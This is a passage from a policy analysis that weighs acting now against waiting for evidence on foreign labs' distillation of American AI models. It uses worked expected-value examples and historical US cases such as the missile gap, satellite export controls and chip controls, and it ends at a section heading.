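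The customer-service judgement also depends on how much reasoning the answers contain. Short, scripted replies contain little for a student model to learn, but in its main pipeline Alibaba had Claude write out its reasoning before every answer. If Alibaba collected the customer-service material in the same way, and Anthropic is right that reasoning carries over between subjects, those answers may also have made Qwen somewhat better at hacking.

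## Comparing action now with waiting for better evidence

A government that suspects a foreign lab of extracting dangerous skills usually has a count of some of the traffic but only a rough estimate of how much the lab's models gained. It can act on that evidence or gather better evidence and decide later, and either choice could be a mistake. Arithmetic can show which facts the choice depends on and how far two people's estimates must differ before they should choose differently, but it can't settle how much extraction matters.

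### Two states and two errors

Suppose extraction either matters a lot, meaning that stopping it would clearly protect the country, or matters little. The government can impose a measure such as sanctions on the lab, or do nothing. In the table, B is the benefit of the measure if extraction matters a lot, and C is what the government loses by imposing it in either case. All results are relative to doing nothing.

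| | Extraction matters much | Extraction matters little |
|---|---|---|
| Act | gain of B − C | loss of C (false alarm) |
| Hold back | no gain, although acting would have brought B − C (missed threat) | no loss |

If p is the probability that extraction matters much, acting is worth this on average:

value of acting now = p × B − C

Holding back is worth zero, so acting is better whenever p × B is larger than C. Dividing both by B gives the break-even probability:

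p* = C / B

Suppose, using invented numbers, that acting has a benefit of 40 if the threat is serious and a cost of 10 either way, in whatever units the government uses to weigh security against trade. The break-even probability is then 10 / 40, or 25 per cent. If the government puts the probability of a serious threat at 40 per cent, the expected net benefit of acting now is 0.4 × 40 − 10 = 6. It should therefore act, even though it thinks the threat will probably prove small, because missing a serious threat would leave it 30 worse off than acting, while a false alarm would leave it only 10 worse off than not acting.

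B is easy to overstate because it counts only the harm that the measure prevents. If extraction would do harm worth 100 and sanctions would stop 40% of it, B is 40. A measure that extractors can easily dodge has a small B, however serious the threat is. Sokhansanj raises this doubt about sanctions, suggesting that they may work better as punishment or foreign policy than as a way to stop distillation.

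The benefit, B, also varies between campaigns. If a measure against a lab suspected of extracting hacking skills would bring a benefit of 100 at the same cost of 10, a probability of 10 per cent is enough to justify it. If a measure against a suspected customer-service campaign would bring a benefit of only 5, no probability is high enough, because the government would lose 5 even if it were certain that the extraction was happening.

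The two states are a simplification, since extraction probably shortened the American lead by between one and six months. The government has to decide how many months count as "much" before anyone can estimate p. Someone who sets the threshold at two months will give a far higher probability than someone who sets it at five, even if they agree about the evidence.

### Waiting for a study

Suppose the government can commission a study first and act only if the study finds a real threat. The study detects a real threat 80 per cent of the time, but it wrongly reports one 30 per cent of the time when extraction matters little.

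If 100 governments were in this position, extraction would matter a lot in 40 cases and little in 60. The study would correctly report a threat in 32 of the 40 and wrongly report one in 18 of the 60, so 50 governments would act, each at the cost of 10.

Labs keep extracting while the researchers work. If the delay loses 30 per cent of the benefit, only 28 of the original 40 is left, and waiting is worth:

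0.32 × 28 − 0.50 × 10 = 8.96 − 5 = 3.96

That is less than the 6 from acting now. If the delay loses nothing, waiting is better:

0.32 × 40 − 0.50 × 10 = 12.8 − 5 = 7.8

The two courses tie when the share lost to delay, d, satisfies this equation:

12.8 × (1 − d) − 5 = 6, so d = 1 − 11 / 12.8 ≈ 14 per cent

If the benefit would have built up evenly over two years, losing 14 per cent of it corresponds to a delay of a little over three months. A six-month study would lose 25 per cent and be worth less than acting now.

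### A cheap step during the study

A government that waits can still make extraction harder in the meantime. Suppose it helps companies to share warnings about fake accounts, at a cost of 0.5, and this cuts the loss from delay to 5 per cent. The benefit left after the study is then 38, and the staged course is worth:

0.32 × 38 − 0.50 × 10 − 0.5 = 12.16 − 5 − 0.5 = 6.66

The staged course is slightly better than acting now and much better than waiting unprotected, but the advantage depends on the interim step working. With the cost of that step included, the staged course is worth the same as acting now if the loss is about 10 per cent. If the step fails and the loss stays at 30 per cent, the staged course is worth only 3.46.

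Doctors face the same choice when they suspect a disease and have an imperfect test. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes two thresholds that Pauker and Kassirer introduced for making this choice. The doctor should rule out the disease without testing if its probability is below the test threshold, and start treatment without waiting for a test if its probability is above the test-treatment threshold.

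In the invented example with the interim step, the government should do nothing if p is below about 14 per cent, take the staged course between 14 and 45 per cent, and act at once above 45 per cent. At 40 per cent, p is near the upper threshold, so the staged course has only a small advantage over acting at once. Without the interim step, a study is worth waiting for only if p is between 17 and 31 per cent.

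### Which inputs change the answer

The next table changes one input at a time. It assumes the government uses the study sensibly and ignores the result if no possible result could justify changing its plan.

| Change to the example | Act now | Wait without protection | Interim step and study | Best course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 3.96 | 6.66 | interim step and study |
| Probability 20% instead of 40% | −2 | 0.48 | 1.58 | interim step and study |
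| Probability 60% | 14 | 7.44 | 12.3 | act now |
| Measure costs 5 instead of 10 | 11 | 6.46 | 9.7 | act now |
| Measure costs 20 | −4 | 0 | 1.66 | interim step and study |
| Study is always right | 6 | 7.2 | 10.7 | interim step and study |
| Study detects 60% of real threats and wrongly reports 40% | 6 | 1.92 | 4.7 | act now |
| False alarm costs 20, justified action still 10 | 0 | 2.16 | 4.86 | interim step and study |
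| Interim step fails, so delay still loses 30% | 6 | 3.96 | 3.46 | act now |

Acting now is best when the threat is probable, the measure has few drawbacks, the study is poor, or nothing can slow the labs down in the meantime. Waiting without protection is never the best course in the table. Even with a perfect study, when waiting is better than acting now, the staged course is better than both.

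A study is a waste of money if the government would act whatever the study found, as in the row with a probability of 60 per cent. There, a finding of no threat would lower the probability only to 30 per cent, which is still above the break-even point after the short delay (10 / 38, or about 26 per cent).

### What better information is worth

A perfect study that took no time would let the government act only when the threat was real. It would then gain 30 in 40 cases out of 100, an average of 12 per case. Without the study, its best course is worth an average of 6. The perfect study is therefore worth 12 − 6 = 6, and no other study can be worth more.

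The imperfect study is worth much less. Even with no delay, it adds only 7.8 − 6 = 1.8, because preventing 42 of the 60 false alarms saves 4.2 and missing 8 of the 40 real threats loses 2.4. A delay that loses 30 per cent of the benefit subtracts 3.84, more than twice what the study adds.

The general formula for the value of perfect information is:

value of information = E[max(act, hold back)] − max(E[act], E[hold back])

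E stands for the average over the possible states. The first term is the average result if the government learns the truth before it chooses, and the second is the best average result if it has to choose first. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) derives an expression of this form for land development decisions and shows that it can't be negative. Fisher adds that an option to postpone has value only because the decision maker expects to learn something by waiting.

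CNAS relies on this condition, probably unintentionally, when it explains that nobody outside the Chinese labs can train the same model with and without the extracted answers. If only that experiment could settle the matter, waiting for it would bring nothing but the losses from delay. But the invented study is far from decisive and would still be worth having if delay did little harm. CNAS also lists evidence that outsiders could collect, including controlled experiments on smaller models, discussions among Chinese developers and a map of the resellers. It expects this evidence to add precision, and a government needs only enough precision to move p across a threshold.

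The usual case for waiting also assumes that information arrives whether or not anyone acts, which Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls "independent learning". But some evidence about extraction arrives only if somebody acts. If companies cut off a lab's access and its next model is late or weak, that suggests its developers depended on the answers they were getting. Waiting would not have produced this evidence, so acting early has an extra benefit that the formula for p* leaves out.

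The reported delay to Zhipu's GLM-5.5 is evidence of this kind, but the new rule on rented chips makes it harder to interpret. According to VOA, some operators that already rent out chips covered by the rule have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue. Part of the rule's effect will therefore come later, so a slowdown this winter would be somewhat better evidence about the defences against distillation than one next summer. A government that wants to learn from its measures should avoid starting them all in the same month.

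### Losses that nobody can undo

The economic theory of waiting comes from decisions about nature. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and a separate paper by the economist Claude Henry the same year studied choices that permanently destroy something whose value is uncertain. The usual example is a forest that its owner can keep or clear for farming. Clearing it is permanent, but an owner who keeps it can learn more and still clear it later. This gives keeping the forest an extra value, which economists call quasi-option value.

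OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of an owner deciding whether to keep or clear a forest. Keeping it is worth 320 in total if it turns out to be very valuable and 60 if it turns out to be ordinary. Clearing it later is worth 140 in either case. An owner who waits a year and then chooses gets 320 or 140, which is better than the 320 or 60 from promising today to keep the forest for ever. Waiting is also better than clearing the forest at once in this example, but it wouldn't be with every set of numbers.

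For extraction, it is less obvious which choice is the irreversible one, like clearing the forest. Someone worried about a trade war would say it is imposing sanctions, while someone worried about hacking would say it is allowing the lab to publish its next model. The OECD describes the same difficulty with climate change. Money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered, but warming may be irreversible too, so the analysis has to include the extra damage done while the government waits.

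The labs' clearest irreversible step is publishing an open-weight model, because copies soon spread beyond the control of any company or government. Wildeford and Bearman cite an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, of how Russian military developers adapt Qwen, DeepSeek and other Chinese models for use in Ukraine. The developers run the models on systems cut off from the internet, for intelligence processing and reconnaissance analysis, so sanctioning Alibaba or DeepSeek afterwards would not remove those copies.

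Wildeford and Bearman also expect American companies to react. Several judge whether a release is safe by its "marginal risk", the danger it adds beyond that of models already available. A capable Chinese model without safeguards raises that baseline, so an American company could release a riskier model and still report little added danger. If they are right, publishing one distilled model can lower the safety standard for many later ones. They give no example of a company that has done this, so the mechanism is plausible but not demonstrated.

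Sanctions and accusations can also do permanent damage. In July 2026 the Chinese commerce ministry threatened "all necessary measures" against American action that harmed Chinese interests, according to The Indian Express' *China accuses US of ‘AI hegemonism’, threatens countermeasures over potential probes*. In September it warned of firm countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, but said it was willing to hold talks with the US government, National Law Review reported. The advisory that prompted the September warning came a few weeks before Xi Jinping was due to visit Washington, with AI on the agenda, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. If Beijing retaliated or withdrew from the talks, lifting the sanctions might not restore the earlier position.

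Labs that change chip suppliers are also slow to change back. According to VOA, Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to build systems on its Ascend chips, and the consultant Paul Triolo regards 2027 as "a critical year" for whether such systems can sustain long training runs. A lab that has rewritten its software for Huawei's chips has less reason to return to Nvidia, even if Washington later apologises. If sanctions over suspected extraction proved mistaken, they could leave American chipmakers with fewer customers and China with a stronger chip industry.

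Legal changes can also last a long time. Sokhansanj fears that if Congress or prosecutors start to treat distillation itself as theft of trade secrets, the idea will spread into private lawsuits and later legislation. Companies that benefited from this legal protection would lobby to keep it, whatever a study later found about Chinese models.

These harms are greater after a false alarm than after a justified action, because allies and trading partners forgive a government more readily when it was right. In the table, the harm from a false alarm therefore rises to 20, while the harm from a justified action stays at 10. At a probability of 40 per cent, acting now is then worth nothing and the staged course is worth 4.86.

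Some measures are much easier to reverse. The Commerce Department lifted its June restrictions on Fable and Mythos within three weeks. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* describes the episode as "a brief exercise" in using export controls. OpenAI suspended users linked to Alibaba over suspected distillation that summer, and could reopen their accounts if it turned out to be wrong. Such steps do little harm if the threat proves small, so a government needs much less evidence to take them. They may also be less effective against a large threat. The Atlantic Council notes that current export rules on AI do not cover the subsidiaries of restricted companies, so a Chinese parent can buy access through a subsidiary in Singapore.

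Threatening sanctions has even fewer downsides, and Washington has done it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of Entity List placements in July, but by mid-October the government had made none over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). The threat kept the option open with almost no downside. It probably won't work for long, because labs that keep extracting without consequences will stop believing it.

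Analysts can also give irreversibility too much attention. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but quasi-option value mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. The OECD found too little evidence to tell whether this is generally true. If the same is true of extraction, a government would gain more from better estimating the capability transferred than from refining its theory of waiting.

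### Deciding without an agreed probability

An official who thinks p is 15 per cent and one who thinks it is 60 per cent will get different answers from the same formula. Several decision rules do not require an agreed value of p.

Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, compares each course with the best course for the state that turns out to be true. The difference is the regret, and the rule picks the course whose largest regret is smallest. Applied to the invented example, with the study's errors averaged out, it gives these figures:

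| Course | Regret if extraction matters much | Regret if it matters little | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Act now | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait without protection | 15.6 | 3 | 15.6 |
| Interim step and study | 8.1 | 3.5 | 8.1 |

The staged course has the smallest worst-case regret. If it weren't available, the government should act now. When the only choices are to act now or never, the rule favours acting whenever B is more than twice C, which amounts to assuming a probability of 50 per cent. The rule's main weakness is that it ignores how unlikely a disaster is, so anyone can justify action by describing a bad enough one. If an official raises B from 40 to 1,000, the regret from never acting becomes much larger.

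In robust decision making, a method that RAND Corporation researchers developed for long-term policy, a government starts with a proposed plan and looks for the assumptions under which it fails. It tests the plan against many combinations of assumptions and prefers a plan that does tolerably well in most of them to one that does best in a single forecast. The table of changed inputs is a small version of this test. The staged course is within 1.7 of the best result in every row except the last, where the interim step doesn't work. An official using this method would spend less time arguing about p and more time finding out whether defences against extraction work.

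The precautionary principle is better known and harder to apply. Its weak form holds that a government may act against a serious danger before it is certain. Hardly anyone disagrees, and *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) reports a complaint that weak versions tend to be trivial for this reason. In an article published by the Cato Institute, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein explains that the strong form also covers threats that are neither serious nor irreversible, and that it reverses the burden of proof. Applied to extraction, the strong form would require the Chinese labs to show that their distillation was harmless.

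Sunstein (2003) objects in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that the strong precautionary principle "leads in no direction at all". Every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk, so a rule that forbids risky options forbids all of them. Doing nothing about extraction might put better hacking tools in criminals' hands, while sanctions might provoke retaliation or strengthen Huawei. Encouraging companies to block suspicious customers might lock out honest ones. In practice, people avoid this problem by paying attention to only one of the risks.

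The rule is more useful if it covers only catastrophic or irreversible harms. Extraction involves irreversible harms on both sides, so even this narrower rule requires comparing their size, which leads back to B and C. Still, a government might reasonably give extra weight to a harm on the scale of a successful attack on the power grid.

*AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), where Bearman works, contains the most openly precautionary argument about extraction. IAPS accepts that people disagree about how serious the threat is, but calls for a precautionary response to distillation attacks "regardless of their current efficacy". If IAPS meant that efficacy was irrelevant, no study could ever change its recommendation, but its actual proposals are milder. It asks the government to consider Entity List placements and to assess the merits of sanctions,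 which officials could do without yet bearing the full consequences of either.

### How the advocates differ on timing

CNAS argues that time for effective action is running out. It says Chinese developers "lock in gains" for the whole Chinese AI industry each time they distil a new generation of American models. It expects those gains to compound, so it sees the loss from delay as large and growing. CNAS also considers the existing evidence strong enough to act on, so in its view p is already above the threshold.

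CNAS's claim about locked-in gains is only partly convincing. A published model remains available, and other developers can learn from it. But answers extracted last year lose much of their value once models improve enough to produce similar ones. If most of the gain fades this way, a government that acts six months late still prevents most of the future harm. The claim is more convincing for skills such as finding software flaws, because an old model can still attack computers that nobody has updated.

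CNAS's plan is also more gradual than its call to act without complete information suggests. It would start with sanctions on the resellers and a ban on supplying AI services to the labs, and move to full blocking sanctions on the labs only if they kept extracting. A finding that they had gained little would not by itself halt the escalation.

Wildeford and Bearman, writing in March 2026, rely less on the size of the effect, which they call disputed. They argue that the labs went ahead because the expected cost was trivial, and that detection without consequences "invites escalation" even on conservative estimates of what extraction achieves. Applied to the example, this means that delay both postpones the benefit of acting and encourages the labs to extract more while the government decides.

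Later events fit this prediction. Anthropic's September disclosure covered more than ten times as many exchanges as its February one. Anthropic may have become better at detecting campaigns, and it gave no dates for the February traffic, so nobody can calculate a growth rate. The increase is probably real, but that doesn't show sanctions would have prevented it. A lab that badly needs the answers might have hidden its accounts better. Wildeford and Bearman add that the response may need to scale as people understand the threat better, which makes their position closer to a staged approach than their recommendations suggest.

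Sokhansanj wants the government to help companies secure their models now, through shared warnings and prosecutions for fraudulent access, and to leave stronger measures until researchers know more. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models, could study whether distillation improves dangerous capabilities, whether it transfers or removes safeguards, and whether existing open-weight models already offer the same capabilities. If the study found a meaningful safety risk, stronger measures could be justified.

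This is the staged course from the invented example. Sokhansanj prefers it mainly because badly aimed rules could shut legitimate open models out of the market and give a few large companies control over what others may learn from their products. But Sokhansanj sets no deadline for the study and does not estimate what the country would lose while it runs. Without both, we can't tell whether the study is worth the wait.

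| Input | CNAS | Wildeford and Bearman | Sokhansanj |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that extraction matters much | already high enough | disputed, but high enough to act | unknown until someone studies it |
| Cost of acting | acceptable if the government escalates in steps | hardly discussed | high if rules treat outputs as property or hurt open models |
| Loss from delay | large and growing | large, because unpunished labs extract more | not estimated |
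| What a study could show | more precision, but no direct measurement | understanding will improve over time | enough to decide on stronger measures |

All of them want companies to detect and block extractors now. They differ mainly over the harm from a false alarm, which only Sokhansanj examines closely, and the harm from delay, which Sokhansanj leaves out. The facts about DeepSeek that Sokhansanj relied on in July have since changed, which should raise p somewhat but doesn't reduce the harm a mistake would do.

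The loss from delay depends on how well the defences work, and the evidence on that is mixed. If other American companies could match the large cuts that Anthropic reports from its newest defences, the loss during a short study would probably fall below 10 per cent, the level at which the staged course and acting now do equally well in the example. But a lab that can't query Claude can turn to GPT or Gemini, and the resellers expect to lose accounts. CNAS found that one of them, CloseAI, lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary operating expenses.

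On this evidence, the staged course looks better than immediate sanctions for campaigns that mainly improve general ability, as long as the study is short. The case for waiting is weaker when a lab has deliberately pursued hacking skills. If the benefit is 100 and the other numbers are unchanged, acting now is worth 30 and the staged course 27.5. Even if the study found no threat, the probability would still be above the break-even point.

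The study also needs an end date. Under the original numbers, once delay has removed about 61 per cent of the benefit, even a positive result no longer justifies the cost of acting. If the benefit builds up evenly over two years, this happens after about 15 months. A government still waiting for results after that has in effect decided not to act.

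## Checking the judgement against earlier decisions made on incomplete evidence

The US government has often had to judge a rival's strength on poor evidence, and it sometimes learned later how good its judgement had been. Four of those decisions are relevant to extraction: those about Soviet missiles around 1960, Soviet collection of Western technology in the 1970s and 1980s, exports of commercial satellites from 1999, and exports of AI chips from 2022. Each time, officials risked raising a false alarm or missing a threat.

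### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States from Soviet territory. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. US intelligence agencies learned a good deal about the missile by following its test flights, but they could not see how many the Soviet Union was building because it kept foreigners out of most of the country.

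The agencies gave a number anyway. Sherman Kent, who oversaw the joint estimates, explained why in a draft note of February 1961 that is included in CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). He wrote that the evidence on production was so fragmentary that analysts would have preferred to give no figure, but that the missile was too dangerous to leave out.

The table shows how much the figures for mid-1961 changed. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird) reports the armed services' separate views in 1960. The last two rows come from the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the declassified text of that September's estimate.

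| Who estimated, and when | Soviet ICBMs or launchers around mid-1961 |
|---|---|
| Agencies jointly, December 1957 | 500 possible |
| Agencies jointly, February 1960 | 140 to 200 |
| Air Force, 1960 | about 200 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | about 50 |
| Air Force, September 1961 | about 50 |
| Agencies jointly, September 1961 | 10 to 25 |

The joint figure of early 1960 was about 6 to 20 times too high. Howard Stoertz, who reviewed the episode for the CIA in 1968, traced the error to the analysts' assumptions. They knew that the Soviet Union could build missiles quickly and thought it had every reason to, so they projected a large, steady build-up. They also reasoned that missiles could have been deployed even though they had no firm evidence of any. Soviet leaders had apparently decided around 1958 to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better design.

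In April 1960, a working group led by an Army intelligence officer reported that the test range at Tyuratam was the only operational ICBM site, which was close to the truth. The group briefed the CIA's director, but the joint estimate had hardly changed by the presidential election that November.

Bird and Bird point out that the highest figures came from the Air Force, the service most likely to gain funding if the Soviet missile force was large. Politicians who wanted to discredit President Eisenhower used leaked estimates, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev falsely boasted of mass-producing missiles. His boasts pushed the estimates up, whereas the Chinese labs say little about extraction, which probably pushes estimates of it down.

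Photographs from the Corona spy satellites did most to correct the error. Bird and Bird write that only full coverage of the possible launch sites could have proved that there was no large force. By September 1961 the agencies had good coverage of more than half the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be, and they cut their estimate sharply without waiting for full coverage.

The missile gap was a false alarm, because the United States had been ahead in ICBMs since 1961 at the latest and probably since 1959. It had already started or speeded up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes.

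The agencies were much better at estimating other missiles. In September 1961 they confirmed their earlier figure of 250 to 300 medium-range launchers, most of them within range of Europe. They also forecast 75 to 125 ICBM launchers for mid-1963, and a later estimate published by the State Department was that 105 to 120 were in operation that October. The same analysts were badly wrong where they had little evidence and about right where they had more. The evidence on extraction is similarly uneven, since there is much better evidence of traffic than of transfer.

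### Soviet collection of Western technology

The missile analysts reached the wrong conclusion by arguing that missing evidence proved nothing, but a few officials who made the same argument about Soviet espionage a decade later were right.

Gus Weiss worked on international economics for the US National Security Council. In *The Farewell Dossier*, he recalls that about a third of a 100-member Soviet farming delegation were known or suspected intelligence officers, and that a visitor to Boeing put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. When Weiss and a few colleagues asked for an investigation, intelligence officials replied that they had no evidence of a grand design. Weiss thought they had forgotten that "having no evidence does not mean it is not true."

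The proof arrived in 1981, when Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB engineer whom French intelligence code-named Farewell, handed over about 4,000 documents on a programme that the KGB had run since 1970. The documents named more than 200 officers who collected technology in the West.

These documents probably supplied some of the figures in the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). But the Los Angeles Times' *Allies Subsidize Soviet Buildup* (1985) reported that officials refused to explain where they got the Soviet estimates. More than 5,000 Soviet military research projects a year benefited from Western equipment or documents in the early 1980s. In 27 per cent of them, engineers shortened or skipped a stage of research. Soviet officials calculated that papers on the American F-18 fighter had saved their radar and aviation industries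 about five years and the equivalent of $55 million.

The Soviet figures came from the people who took the technology, so nobody outside China has comparable figures for AI capability extraction. For about two-thirds of the projects, the ministries recorded only a higher "technical level", which may not mean much. The Defense Department acknowledged that Soviet managers tended to inflate their savings, but thought these totals were conservative. It also found that the Soviet Union took about as long as before to field a new weapon. The weapons were better, so anyone looking only for earlier deliveries would have missed the effect.

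Even with such documents, officials gave different success rates. Weiss writes that the KGB's collectors met two-thirds to three-quarters of their requirements, while the Defense Department said that Soviet agencies met about one-third each year. Both could be right, because collectors who met a third of the outstanding requests each year would have met about 70 per cent of any original list after three years.

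The Western response relied heavily on counterintelligence. NATO governments expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet officers and their sources, and the CIA let the KGB acquire altered designs and parts that would later fail. Weiss proposed that deception and describes it as a great success, so his account of its effects calls for some caution. The Reagan administration also tightened export controls.

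A panel of former officials, executives and academics reviewed those controls for the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. In *Findings and Key Judgments of the Panel*, the panel agreed that the Soviet effort was large and had in some cases played an important part in modernising Soviet weapons. But it found that espionage accounted for many of the most significant gains and that export controls could not stop espionage. It also found the control lists too broad to administer well. When the panel asked the Defense Department why some low-level products were on the lists, the department gave no answer.

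The two sides also disagreed about the cost. According to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*, a draft of the study estimated that the controls directly caused losses of $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs in 1985. The Pentagon had calculated that if the Soviet military obtained the restricted technology, the United States would have to spend an extra $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion to keep up. The panel doubted this estimate and could not get the data behind it. Richard Perle, an assistant defence secretary, replied that the panel included officers of Hewlett-Packard and General Electric, which had money at stake.

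The US government missed the threat for most of a decade, then responded with some measures that fit the problem and others that were much broader than the evidence supported.

### Commercial satellites, 1999 to 2014

American companies launched some of their satellites on Chinese rockets in the 1990s. After two launches failed, engineers from the satellite makers Hughes and Loral discussed the causes with the Chinese side. Hoffner (2020) explains in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* that an insurer had demanded an inquiry into the 1996 failure, and that no US official took part in it. The companies' licences covered the satellites but not information about the rockets. Members of Congress feared that the advice would also help China build ballistic missiles.

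As with extraction, nobody could measure how much China had learned. A US government team concluded in 1998 that the inquiry might have helped China find the fault faster and could make its rockets more reliable. In *China*, a Congressional Research Service chronology, Kan (2003) counts 28 successful Chinese launches since the failures. That record is consistent with the advice having helped, but Chinese engineers may have solved the problem themselves.

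Congress responded in the autumn of 1998 by moving commercial satellites to the US Munitions List, which covers weapons and military equipment and carries much stricter export rules, known as ITAR. It passed the change over the Clinton administration's opposition and before the Cox Committee, a House committee that investigated transfers of technology to China, approved its report on 30 December, though accounts often trace the change to the committee's findings. The new rules took effect on 15 March 1999. These dates come from an earlier edition of the same chronology, Kan (2001), in *China*.

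American manufacturers soon complained that they were losing customers to European rivals, some of which advertised "ITAR-free" satellites. Estimates of the loss vary widely. The table uses figures from Hoffner, The Space Review and a Breaking Defense opinion article that cites the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

| Where the figures appear | US market share before the change | US market share afterwards |
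|---|---|---|
| The Space Review | 83% on average | 50% |
| Breaking Defense | about 70% | under 30% by 2008 |
| Air Force-led study of 2007, quoted by Hoffner | 63% in 1996 to 1998 | 41% in 2002 to 2005 |
| Industry figures, quoted by Hoffner | not given | 69% in 2013 |

Hoffner uses the last figure to argue that the controls did much less damage than the industry claimed, because American companies recovered their share while the controls were still in force. The industry records a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, usually at least three years after the order, so some of the early decline probably came from orders placed before 1999. The telecommunications crash of the early 2000s also hurt American companies. Hoffner admits that the US share might have been higher still without the controls.

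Estimates of lost sales also differ widely. Companies told the Air Force-led study that they had lost $2.35 billion in foreign sales between 2003 and 2006, or about $590 million a year. The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade body, put the loss of satellite manufacturing revenue at $21 billion between 1999 and 2009, or roughly $2 billion a year. Both figures came from people who wanted looser rules.

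The government's own verdict was more damaging. The Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) reported that keeping commonly available satellites on the munitions list brought "no noticeable benefit to national security", because foreign buyers could get similar satellites elsewhere. The departments had an interest in this conclusion because they wanted the president to regain authority over the list, but a defence ministry does not often argue for looser controls. The departments also warned that even ordinary satellites could give a less experienced country basic military communications, and they wanted to keep licensing them, but under the lighter rules for civilian goods with military uses.

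Congress was right that China had received help it should not have had. But the violations concerned rockets, while the law restricted satellites, including those sold to allies. Most of the damage came from restricting the wrong export.

### Advanced chips from October 2022

On 7 October 2022, nearly eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Officials believed computing power would matter for military AI, but they could not know how much the controls would slow Chinese developers.

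Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, soon offered Chinese customers versions of its best products with slower connections between chips, which the rule allowed. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on one of them, the H800. The Commerce Department closed that gap in October 2023, a year after the first rule, and has kept adjusting the controls since, most recently with a November 2026 rule on overseas data centres. The controls have also been loosened at times, as when the administration approved Nvidia sales in December 2025.

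Assessments from 2025 and 2026 support both sides. 80,000 Hours reports a sixteenfold American advantage in AI computing power, which fits the view that the controls work. But American companies have also spent far more on data centres, so the controls don't explain the whole difference. Chinese models have nevertheless stayed only months behind. Supporters of the controls can answer that the gap would have closed without them, but nobody can test that.

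The behaviour of Chinese companies is better evidence that the controls constrain them. They rent chips abroad and collect answers from American models. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money. The controls have also given Chinese labs a reason to move to Huawei's chips.

Officials were right in 2022 about the importance of computing power, which has mattered more than most people then expected. Four years later, it is still unclear how much the controls slowed China, so nobody can yet call the decision a success or a false alarm.

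### How extraction differs

| Case | Wait for good evidence | Main witnesses | Was the activity lawful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile gap | nearly 4 years | US intelligence agencies and armed services | yes |
| Soviet collection | about 10 years | a few officials, then a KGB officer | visits and some purchases were, espionage was not |
| Satellites | about 13 years, to the 2012 review | government investigators on the harm, industry on the cost | satellite exports were, the unlicensed rocket advice was not |
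| Chips | over 4 years so far | chipmakers, AI labs and outside analysts | yes, until the rules |
| Extraction | nearly 2 years so far, none yet on transfer | the companies whose models the labs extracted from | distillation generally is, fraudulent access is not |

AI changes much faster than missiles or satellites did. A satellite takes three years or more to go from order to launch, which is longer than the whole public dispute about extraction. The agencies could leave their missile estimate uncorrected until 1961 and still have a useful forecast for 1963. A study of what Chinese models learned in 2026 may be of little use for judging the models of 2028. Waiting does more harm when the technology changes this fast, but a measure designed around this year's methods may also soon stop working.

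The witnesses' incentives also differ from those in the earlier cases. In the satellite and Soviet cases, American companies wanted to sell abroad and argued against controls, which gave Congress a well-informed opposing view. Anthropic, the main witness on extraction, has no sales in China to lose. American businesses that build on Chinese open-weight models could lose a lot, but they know nothing about the account records. A government should therefore expect to hear more about the harm from extraction than about the harm from acting against it, and it will have to seek out evidence of the latter.

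Soviet visits to American companies show how much damage a lawful activity can do. Weiss describes a delegation of Soviet computer experts who obtained visas to visit a watch company on Long Island. Three days before they arrived, they asked to add nearly every American computer and semiconductor firm to the trip, which broke no rule but left the Defense Department too little time to object. Banning all scientific visits would have prevented this, but it would have done great harm to American science. A ban on distillation would do similar harm to honest developers.

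### Why four cases are not a base rate

Four hand-picked cases can't show whether Washington usually exaggerates or usually reacts too late. Even if the four had been drawn at random and two had been false alarms, the standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share of false alarms would run from about 7 to 93 per cent.

The cases are also far from a random sample. People remember the missile gap because satellites exposed a huge mistake, and the Farewell documents because a spy supplied an unusually complete answer. Suspicions that officials quietly dropped, rightly or wrongly, leave much less of a record. All four cases involve the United States, and none shows the government deliberately waiting and turning out to be right.

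Sorting the cases also depends partly on judgement. Someone who stresses the rocket advice would call the satellite law a justified response, while someone who stresses the lost sales would call it a false alarm. Calculating a base rate would require a list of every occasion when officials suspected a foreign technological threat on partial evidence, with the results classified by rules the researcher had set beforehand. These cases show how errors happen, but without a base rate they are no reason to raise or lower the probability that extraction matters much.

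### Acting early, narrowly and with a way back

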